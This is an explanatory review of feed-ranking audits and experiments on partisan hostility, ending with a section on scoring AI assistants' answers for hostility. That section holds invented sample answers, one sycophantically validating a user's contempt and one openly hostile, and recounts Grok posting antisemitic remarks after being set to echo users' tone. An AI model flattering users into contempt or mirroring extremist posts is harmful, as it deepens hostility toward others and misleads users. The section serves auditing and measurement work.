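Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) conducted an early audit of this kind, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*. They used a browser extension to compare users' timelines with what the accounts they followed had posted, and found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. Milli and colleagues point out that such amplification may give users what they want, since users may prefer the more emotional tweets by the people they follow and have no way to ask for only those. To test this explanation, researchers have to ask users which tweets they want.

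### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users between February 11 and 27, 2023, and published the results in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The survey asked about both sets of tweets. Some participants completed it up to four times, for a total of 1,730 responses.

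The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and the analysis. These are the main results:

| Measure | Chronological | Ranked | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets with out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Author's anger, all tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets (0 to 4) | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's change in feeling about the out-group (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
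| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

*From Milli and colleagues. The averages for political tweets include some users whom the comparison in the last column leaves out.*

The ranked feed had about three more hostile tweets per hundred than the baseline, an increase of more than a third. On average, the two feeds shared 2.35 of their ten tweets, so the whole difference comes from the other seven or eight.

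A ranked feed could score higher on animosity just by showing more politics, because the researchers counted every nonpolitical tweet as free of animosity. But among political tweets alone, about 46% expressed animosity in the ranked feed, compared with 38% in the chronological one.

The 0.75 SD for anger in political tweets represents about 0.3 points on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers divided those 0.3 points by the SD for all tweets, so that readers could compare the result with the 0.47 in the row above. That SD is small because most tweets aren't political and express little anger, which makes the 0.75 look large.

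The wording of the animosity question is a bigger concern. For a right-leaning tweet, the question was whether the author was "expressing anger, frustration, or hostility towards a person or group on the Left". That would include frustration with a senator's vote, which many people would call ordinary criticism. The 11.6% therefore probably overestimates out-group animosity. The comparison between feeds could still be about right, but only if ranking doesn't favor frustrated criticism more than it favors real hostility.

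To check the readers' judgments, Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the questions about each tweet's leaning, its author's emotions and its animosity, and the results were in the same direction. This eases the concern that readers see more outrage than authors feel, since a language model has no personal history with the people in a reader's feed. But GPT-4 answered the same broad question about "frustration", so its agreement doesn't show that the tweets were hostile rather than just critical. It also read only the text, without images or linked pages, and couldn't check how the tweets made readers feel.

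Readers felt slightly worse about the other side after reading tweets from either feed, and the effect was about a third larger for the ranked tweets. Both left-leaning and right-leaning users showed this effect.

The sample leaned heavily to the left, with only 188 of the 806 participants leaning right. 53% of participants were under 35. The researchers looked only at the first ten tweets in each feed, though their results were similar when they used only the first five.

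### What people choose and what they say they want

In economics, a person's *revealed preference* is what their behavior suggests they want, and their *stated preference* is what they say they want when asked. An engagement ranker relies mainly on revealed preference, treating a click or a reply as a sign that the user wants more posts like it.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But when Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, the ranked tweets scored only slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, and the ranked political tweets scored lower. This suggests that the ranking wasn't just finding the political tweets that users would have picked for themselves. Participants were still mildly positive about the ranked political tweets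 on average, giving them 0.47 on a scale where 0 is "indifferent" and 1 is "yes".

It isn't obvious whether people's real preferences are reflected in what they actually choose or in what they would ideally choose. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on each. People were more likely to take the recommendations based on their actual choices, and they enjoyed them more. But they also felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less inclined to use the service again.

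Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each user had judged, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than the ranked feed.

The new feed reduced hostile tweets almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the ranked feed. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and the two feeds did not differ significantly in how their tweets made readers feel about either side.

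Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include three that attack Democrats and three that attack Republicans. She says "no" to the first three and "yes" to the others, so the only hostile tweets in a feed based on her answers are the three that attack Republicans. For a Republican shown the same twenty tweets, the remaining hostile tweets might be the three that attack Democrats. Both users would be more satisfied, and the count of all hostile tweets would halve for both, but each would see as much hostility toward the other side as before.

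People often approve of hostility they agree with, so a high score on any measure of user approval, including likes, satisfaction ratings and survey answers, isn't evidence that content is harmless. Researchers who use these measures should also have someone other than the user label attacks, and should count attacks on the user's own side separately from attacks on the other side.

A feed can reduce hostility without showing people tweets they like less, though. Because the stated-preference question had only three possible answers, many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without animosity, instead of at random, the feed had much less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side. Stated preference stayed the same because the swapped tweets had equal scores. A platform with thousands of candidate posts would have more room for such swaps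 than the researchers, who had twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement ranker.

A feed built by asking people about one post at a time may also be more one-sided than they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged a news feed as a whole and considered the balance of perspectives in it. Someone could say "no" to every post from the other side and still say a good feed should include some.

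The finding may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own group.

### Values and replies

Asking users about their values instead of individual posts is a broader way to find out what they care about. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much each value on a standard list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, mattered to them. The researchers then used a language model trained on human labels to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed.

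The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to be promoted into the ranked "For You" feed. They compared only posts from followed accounts, so strangers' posts couldn't affect the result. X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and societal security, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone.

To compare this with what users cared about, they calculated a rank correlation for each person. It is 1 if the values a person cares about most are also the ones the feed promotes most, in exactly the same order, and −1 if the order is reversed. These are the averages:

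| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that the ranked feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 | |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 | |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 | |

*From Epstein and colleagues.*

The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The ranking then mildly disadvantaged posts expressing Democrats' values (a correlation of −0.229). For Republicans the correlation was close to zero, and in a preregistered replication it was slightly positive (0.037, compared with −0.199 for Democrats).

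A post can conflict with a reader's values without being hostile. For example, a warm post about keeping up family traditions could count as misaligned for a Democrat who ranks tradition low. Epstein and colleagues didn't measure out-group animosity or ragebait, so the headline in 404 Media goes further than the data.

The researchers explain the mismatch by suggesting that people reply to posts they object to, and the ranking treats those replies as interest. Democrats' replies fit this pattern, since the posts they replied to matched their values less well than the ones they liked or reposted. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates this by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagement was likes and reposts, which went to posts that matched users' values.

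The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies were only 6.8% of engagement. If that percentage refers to the same 961 events, the result for both parties rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues argue that replies could still influence the feed, despite being rare, because X weights a reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. But that ratio comes from the 2023 weights, and X published no newer ones until 2026, so we don't know the ratio in use when the researchers collected their data. Another possible cause of the gap between the parties is that posts expressing Republicans' values attracted more engagement across the platform, so the ranking may have learned to favor them for everyone.

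Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested causally whether angry replies were steering Democrats' feeds. X's change to the reply weight in 2026 offers a partial test, because a reply to a friend's post now has four times the weight of other replies. If the explanation is right, a repeat of the audit should find a smaller mismatch. X has also changed many other weights, so the comparison would be imperfect, but an unchanged mismatch would count against the explanation.

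## Changing the feed and surveying its users

An audit can show that a ranked feed carries more hostile posts than a chronological one, and Milli and colleagues also found in theirs that readers felt slightly worse after reading them. But to test whether the ranking made people more hostile than they would otherwise have been, researchers have to change some people's feeds, leave other people's alone, and survey both groups afterward.

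Researchers have to choose at random whose feed changes, because people who choose different feeds also differ in other ways. Among the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 63% of those who had been using the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56% of those on the ranked feed. The chronological-feed users were also older and more likely to use X for hard news. If one group disliked the other party more, the feed would be only one of several possible reasons.

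The group with unchanged feeds also shows what the news would have done to people's feelings anyway. A common way to use it is to subtract its change from the other group's:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{changed feed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{usual feed}}$$

Suppose that during a bitter campaign, people with the usual feed cool toward the other party from 30 degrees to 26, while people with the changed feed cool from 30 to 28. The effect of the change is −2 − (−4), or +2 degrees, even though both groups cooled. Most of the experiments below took place around American elections, so a feed that researchers say "warmed" people may only have slowed their cooling.

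### The null result at Facebook and Instagram

In the best-known experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization, which they measured between two weeks and three months after the start. Other teams working with Meta reduced reshared posts, showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political ads. Stray and colleagues summarize all these experiments as null results on political attitudes, including polarization.

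One explanation is that a chronological feed is a blunt way to reduce hostility. It removes everything the ranking did, including any demotion of posts that users would have reported, and in this case it also showed people more political content. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the organizers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives the choice of algorithms as the most likely reason that the Challenge found an effect and the Meta teams did not.

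Another is that Facebook's ranked feed was unusual at the time. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, show that these changes reduced the amount of misinformation in the feed, and they object that Guess and colleagues didn't account for them. For part of the study, then, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that carried less misinformation than usual. The objection applies most strongly to their conclusions about misinformation. Nobody has shown that the emergency changes also removed enough partisan hostility to hide an effect on people's feelings.

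### Switching the algorithm on and switching it off

Switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects, either. Gauthier and colleagues could test both switching it on and switching it off without X's cooperation, because in 2023 X let users choose between the ranked and the chronological feed. At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for the seven weeks.

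The conservative shift of 0.12 SD appeared only among people who started on the chronological feed and switched to the ranked one. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who switched the other way, none of these views changed. That comparison had 3,759 people and the first had 1,206, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of change.

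Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching back wouldn't remove them. By the end, the share of chronological-feed posts that came from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one, a relative increase of 60%. This estimate comes from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension. It is direct evidence that a chronological baseline already reflects some of the ranking's influence.

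People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier or harder to influence than people who kept the default. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that reweighting can't rule out differences in personality.

Account-following could explain why policy views didn't change on Meta's platforms, but it does less to explain the results on affective polarization. If the ranked feed caused lasting dislike of the other side, that dislike should have risen among people who switched the algorithm on. The estimated effects of switching it on and of switching it off were both close to zero.

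One team changed people's feelings about the parties in a week, although Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these feelings may be too rigid to change in seven weeks.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

That team used a browser extension to rearrange the feed. When a user opens X in a desktop browser, the extension intercepts the posts that X sends, forwards them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displays them in the new order. This doesn't require X's agreement. However, the extension can't change the feed in the phone app, and it can only work with the posts that X chose to send.

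Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran two such experiments in parallel during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in total. (*Science* published the final version in November 2025.) After a three-day baseline, the extension rearranged the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, it moved posts down if a language model had flagged them as AAPA (antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity), though participants could still find them by scrolling far enough. In the other, it inserted AAPA posts that matched the participant's politics higher in the feed. The researchers took these posts from other participants' feeds because they didn't have access to X's full stock of posts.

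Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in the original order. Opening the feed took about three seconds longer for everyone, so the delay can't explain the differences between groups.

| Difference from the control group | AAPA posts moved down | AAPA posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
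| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

*From Piccardi and colleagues.*

The estimated effects on warmth were about the same size in both directions, but the two treatments changed the feed by different amounts. Participants saw 158 posts a day on average, of which very roughly 17 were AAPA at the start. Moving these posts down removed about 15 of the 17, while moving others up added about 4. Each added post may have had a larger effect because the added posts were more extreme, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports, or because they came from the participant's own side and attacked the other. The difference per post might also be chance, because both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the decrease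 in warmth, for example, runs from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees.

If hostile posts from the reader's own side caused the harm, that is a problem for feeds based on stated preference, because users in Milli and colleagues' audit tended to say they wanted those posts.

The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the study, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that they were probably short-lived. The survey's wording makes that conclusion less certain. According to the notes with the public data for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), it asked people how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media *last week*, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time". That was the week of the treatment, so the result doesn't directly show that the anger faded after the feeds went back to normal. People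 may have been angrier for a few moments at a time and not remembered it, or the scale may have been too coarse to detect a small difference.

Because AAPA covers more than hostility, there is also some doubt about which property of the posts changed people's feelings. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw a higher share of posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship or biased evaluation of facts ended up colder toward the other party. The last two kinds of post aren't necessarily hostile to anyone. The analysis doesn't establish causes, since the experiment didn't randomize the kinds separately.

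Moving AAPA posts down also made the feed less political. If ordinary posts of all kinds filled the gaps, the political share of the feed would have fallen from 32% to about 25%. Some of the warming could therefore come from seeing less political content. The Meta experiment is weak evidence against this, because its participants saw more political content without becoming detectably more polarized. A cleaner design would replace each hostile political post with a civil one about the same subject.

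### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition to design feeds that would improve how people get along. Stray and colleagues tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on users of Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Their browser extension could reorder, insert and delete posts. It returned every feed, altered or not, after a fixed half-second delay.

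The five algorithms took quite different approaches:

| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
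| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

*From Stray and colleagues.*

Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 SD and the thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers had committed in advance to pooling the algorithms, so they didn't pick the best ones afterward. The experiment was too small to distinguish the five from each other, so the table can't be used to rank them.

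All five estimates pointed toward less polarization, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many kinds of intervention might work. But the study compared all five algorithms with the same control group. If that group became a little more polarized than average by chance, all five algorithms would appear to reduce polarization, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

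Another reason for caution is that the team preregistered ten primary outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold for significance. A result of this size needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

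The lack of an effect on news knowledge is odd, given that one algorithm added news. It suggests that Add News didn't work by informing people, or at least not about the headlines in the quiz. Gauthier and colleagues' data make the result for Add News even harder to interpret. News outlets accounted for 27% of posts in X's chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, so people who switched to the chronological feed got a bigger increase in news than Add News could provide, yet their polarization didn't change. The choice of outlets probably explains the difference. A chronological feed shows outlets that people already follow, many of which they presumably agree with, while Add News drew on outlets from across the political spectrum.

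Users reported a worse experience with the altered feeds. The team asked whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful or had a negative experience on each platform, and the combined score fell by 0.038 SD. The drops were largest for Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). One of these was also one of the two algorithms that significantly reduced polarization.

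The algorithms started between early September and early October, and the final survey was in mid-January. The polarization result therefore reflects three to four months of altered feeds, although the experiment is often described as lasting six. This is much longer than the week Piccardi and colleagues studied. The team showed that an effect was present while the altered feeds were still running, but not that it grows or that it would last if the feeds went back to normal. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge goes further than this evidence when it describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding".

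### Whether a calmer feed costs the platform attention

A company is more likely to adopt a less hostile feed if people keep using it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and accounts of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment conflict.

Their 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time spent on X, the number of sessions, or the rates at which people liked and reposted what they saw. Press accounts of the published version differ from the preprint. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they saw fewer posts overall and engaged with those they saw at slightly higher rates.

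Some of this is a difference between totals and rates. Someone who used to see 100 posts a day and like 5 of them might now see 80 and like 4.4. Their likes would have fallen by 12%, but their like rate would have risen from 5% to 5.5%. The preprint reports liking and reposting as rates, while the published data include both the rates and the number of posts each person viewed, liked and reposted.

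The preprint and ScienceBlog still partly conflict. The preprint found no significant difference in time spent. It also gives a lower like rate for people with fewer hostile posts (4.15%, against 4.96% in the control group), though that difference could be due to chance, while ScienceBlog reports slightly higher engagement rates. On balance, a modest drop in total use seems likely, but it is uncertain whether engagement rates rose or fell.

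A drop would fit with the experiment in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2022). They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from people's feeds, and people spent less time there. The experiment tested cause and effect, unlike the large studies that correlate words with shares.

Stray and colleagues got a different result on X, where their algorithms increased active time by an average of 0.32 minutes a day. The researchers say they don't know why. The algorithms reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and one of them, Diverse Approval, also significantly reduced it on X. The average changes are all tiny, at about 20 seconds a day or less, compared with the average of 44 minutes a day that Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open. Still, the increase on X suggests that the company's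 ranking doesn't maximize the time people spend there, so making a feed less hostile need not always make it less popular.

### How hostile people think everyone else is

A feed might change what people believe about others' feelings without changing their own. Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago, led by William Brady, tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own feed algorithms. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which *Nature* published. Over the eight weeks surrounding the 2024 election, the team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. The first was chronological, and the second ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to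 people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to constructive posts.

Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Unlike auditors of X, the researchers wrote the ranking themselves, so they knew exactly what they were comparing. But their ranker only imitates the ones large platforms use.

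People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* adds that they overestimated the hostility. This fits with Brady's earlier work on mock feeds, in which people gave the angriest posts extra weight when they judged a whole network. Perceived hostility is a different outcome from the thermometer ratings in the other experiments, because someone can conclude that everyone around them hates Republicans without liking Republicans any less.

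The feed also made people worse at judging what others found acceptable, but the two accounts differ on the direction of the error. The university quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, whereas Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated how acceptable others found toxic language. Kellogg's version fits better with the researchers' surprise at the result, because Brady had expected heated feeds to make people overestimate others' tolerance of extreme views.

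The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. Because the team changed several things at once, the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from muting people who post constantly or from removing toxic posts. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not hold on a platform where supporters of the two parties regularly encounter each other.

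### Why the effects on feelings differ

Four of these experiments measured people's own feelings about the other side:

| Experiment | What changed | Time until the last survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological, on Facebook and Instagram | About 3 months | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological or the reverse, on X | About 7 weeks | No detectable effect |
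| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more AAPA posts, on X | About 1 week | Warmth up 2.11 degrees or down 2.48 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms, on Facebook, X and Reddit | 3 to 4 months | Gap narrower by 1.48 degrees |

The results of the four experiments in the table may be compatible, although two seem to have found an effect and two seem to have found none. For people who switched to the ranked feed, Gauthier and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.004 SD on a composite of affective polarization and partisanship. Their reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.035 SD, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Stray and colleagues' 0.027 SD.

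Piccardi and colleagues found a larger effect, but they also changed the feed more. They cut AAPA posts from about 10.6% of the feed to about 1%, a drop of nearly ten posts in every hundred. In Milli and colleagues' audit, the ranked feed had only about three more hostile posts per hundred than the chronological one. If three posts have a third of the effect of ten, switching feeds should change people's warmth by around 0.7 degrees. Stray and colleagues found a standard deviation of 35 degrees for the thermometer gap, so this change would be 0.02 SD, also too small for Gauthier and colleagues to detect.

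This calculation is rough because it mixes two definitions of hostility and data from two different years of X, and it assumes that effects are proportional to the number of posts. The experiment that added AAPA posts found an equally large effect from a much smaller change in the feed. Based on that result, three extra posts per hundred should cool people's feelings by about 3 degrees, which Gauthier and colleagues would probably have detected. So either the posts added in that experiment were unusually inflammatory, or the 3-degree estimate is too high.

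The studies also differed in how much of their participants' reading the researchers could alter. Piccardi and colleagues told people to use X only in a desktop browser, and they excluded the quarter of candidates whose feeds were less than 5% political. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on desktop, so most of that use could still have been on phones, where the extension didn't work. If both studies had used the same algorithm, we would expect a bigger effect in Piccardi and colleagues' participants.

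Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees refers to a gap between two ratings, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 refers only to the rating of the other party. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. Their participants warmed to the other party by 0.025 SD, or about half a degree if such ratings have an SD of about 20. Stray and colleagues' experiment was longer but probably had a much smaller effect on this shared measure. Its limited reach on phones, the choice of algorithms, or people getting used to a calmer feed might explain the difference.

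### Effects that one user's feed can't reveal

These experiments changed what some people read without changing other users' incentives to post. For example, a politician whose attacks on the other party usually draw 10,000 replies would not notice if researchers hid the attacks from a few hundred people, and she would keep posting them. If the platform stopped promoting such attacks to anyone, she might get 1,000 replies and try something else. Milli and colleagues make this objection to the Meta experiment, arguing that moving some users to a chronological feed can't show how ranking influences users' attitudes through the kinds of posts it rewards.

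Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, both for this reason and because less polarized people may share less polarizing material. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it in a live feed. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what its users posted, liked or shared over two months, so any influence readers have on each other may be weak or slow. Writers could also adapt by learning to express the same contempt in terms the classifier doesn't recognize.

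To measure these effects, a platform could randomize whole communities instead of individuals. It would pick groups of people who mostly follow each other, change the feed for everyone in half the groups, and track what people write and how they feel. This needs far more participants, because people in one community resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand strangers.

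Members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, a project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use feeds like the ones the team tested. It would reach phones as well as desktops, but people who choose such a feed will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would have the same flaw as comparing X users by the feed they prefer. By contrast, X's change to its reply weights in 2026 applied to everyone who posts, so no one was left on the old ranking for comparison.

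## Applying feed measures to assistants' answers

An auditor can run any of the measures for posts on an assistant's answers, since both are text. But researchers developed these measures for short public posts, and a polite answer that encourages contempt can score as less divisive or hostile than a fair one.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a Democrat asks an assistant, "Why do Republican voters hate poor people? They're cheering the food aid cuts." Here are three invented answers:

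- **Balanced:** "Most Republican voters don't hate poor people. Many Republicans think food aid discourages work, or that states and churches would run it better. Other Republicans, including some who get food aid themselves, want to keep it as it is. Democrats reply that the cuts will leave children hungry."
- **Agreeing:** "You're right, and I can see why you've had enough. They know exactly what these cuts do, and they back them every time. There's no reasoning with people like that. You've already given them more chances than most people would."
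- **Hostile:** "Republicans hate poor people and always have. They have no shame. They'd watch a child go hungry and laugh, and they invent every figure they quote about food aid. Don't eat with them, and never let your party make a deal with them."

Scoring them by hand gives roughly this:

| Measure | Balanced | Agreeing | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group mentions | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral-emotional words | 1 | 0 | 2 |
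| AAPA points (4 or more is a flag) | 0 | 0 or 1 | 4 |

The balanced answer has the most out-group mentions because it's hard to explain what a group thinks without naming the group. Its only moral-emotional word is "hate", which appears in a sentence denying that Republicans hate anyone.

The agreeing answer uses "they" throughout, and the name appears only in the question. A model that applies the AAPA checks to the answer alone may not classify it as political, and would then exclude it at the first step. If the model identifies who "they" are, it might give the answer one point for partisan animosity, still far below the threshold of four.

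Toxicity scores have the same weakness. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) includes a five-point toxicity scale for chatbots' responses, whose cleanest score is for text with a "polite, factual, and professional tone". The agreeing answer is polite, but a careful grader could still mark it down for "implicit prejudice", which the scale counts as mild toxicity, only if the grader knew whom the answer was about.

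Kim and colleagues told their chatbot to stay respectful, sent it both offensive and civil partisan messages, and scored its replies for toxicity with Perspective. The highest score was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bot's conversations with real participants gave similar results. But how polarized participants were afterward depended on which party the bot claimed to support. Two chatbots with low toxicity scores may therefore differ in their effect on hostility.

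Labels for particular kinds of rhetoric would work better. Gerard and colleagues point out that hostile rhetoric can avoid openly toxic language. The phrase "people like that" arguably fits two of their six mechanisms, because it sets Republicans apart and expresses contempt for them.

### Overt hostility: Grok in July 2025

Simple classifiers work well enough when an assistant is openly hostile. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler in public replies to users on X. xAI deleted posts and apologized. A toxicity or hate-speech classifier would probably have flagged much of this material. AAPA is less suitable because most of its checks concern the other political party. Under Ferrara's rule, attacks on Jews as a group count as identity hate, not partisan hostility.

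Timing would have been the harder problem for an outside auditor. xAI said the fault came from an update to the software around the bot, not from the underlying language model, and that the update was active for about 16 hours. An auditor who tested Grok once a week, at a random time, would have had about a one-in-ten chance of testing it during those hours. Someone who tested the model directly, instead of the bot on X, might have missed the fault. The company, however, could run a classifier that needs little computing power on every public reply.

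xAI also said that the bot's instructions had told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. Even in this case, users supplied some of the hostility.

### Why answers are harder to score than posts

A feed selects posts that other people wrote, so an auditor can count the hostile ones and report their share. An assistant writes its own text, often at length, and one contemptuous sentence may appear among twenty fair ones. If the auditor scores the whole answer, that sentence may barely change the result. Scoring each sentence separately would find it, but would remove the context needed to tell whether "They are heartless" is the assistant's own verdict or part of its summary of what critics think.

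Users also choose the topic, and a topic's vocabulary can affect a score however people discuss it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot about either government surveillance or the claim "Social Media Makes People Stupid". The researchers masked topic keywords when scoring participants' messages for emotion and toxicity, so that the subject's vocabulary wouldn't be mistaken for real feeling. An auditor could similarly mask words that an answer repeats from the question, which would remove the balanced answer's only moral-emotional word.

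In a private conversation, the other side may be a spouse or an employer. Suppose someone writes, "My husband forgot my birthday again", and the assistant replies, "He's shown you how little you matter to him." A list of politicians or party names won't match that answer, and AAPA's filter for political posts will discard it. In their audit, Milli and colleagues counted every nonpolitical tweet as free of animosity, which was reasonable for a study of partisan hostility but would miss answers like this one.

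A grader can check an answer for hostility toward a user's husband if the auditor names him as the target. Ferrara's detector already works somewhat like this, since it scores each tweet together with a possible target. However, the auditor usually has only the user's account of the husband. A harsh answer may be a sensible warning if he has been violent, but the same words would be unfair if he had only forgotten a birthday. Without the facts, a grader can't always distinguish the two cases.

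A grader usually has to see the question to identify the target, but it may then count the user's hostility as the assistant's. Piccardi and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem with posts that quoted other posts. The toxicity prompts in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) come in two versions that could help check for this. One shows the grader only a comment, and the other also shows the earlier comment it replies to, with an instruction to rate only the reply. An auditor could use both versions on an assistant's answers and have people read the answers whose scores differ.

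Hostility can also build up over a conversation without any single answer crossing a threshold. An assistant might begin by calling a user's coworkers thoughtless, agree five messages later that they don't respect her, and end by telling her she is better off without them. One way to measure this is to ask the same question in a new conversation and again after ten messages of complaints, then compare the scores of the two answers.

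### "We are" and "They are"

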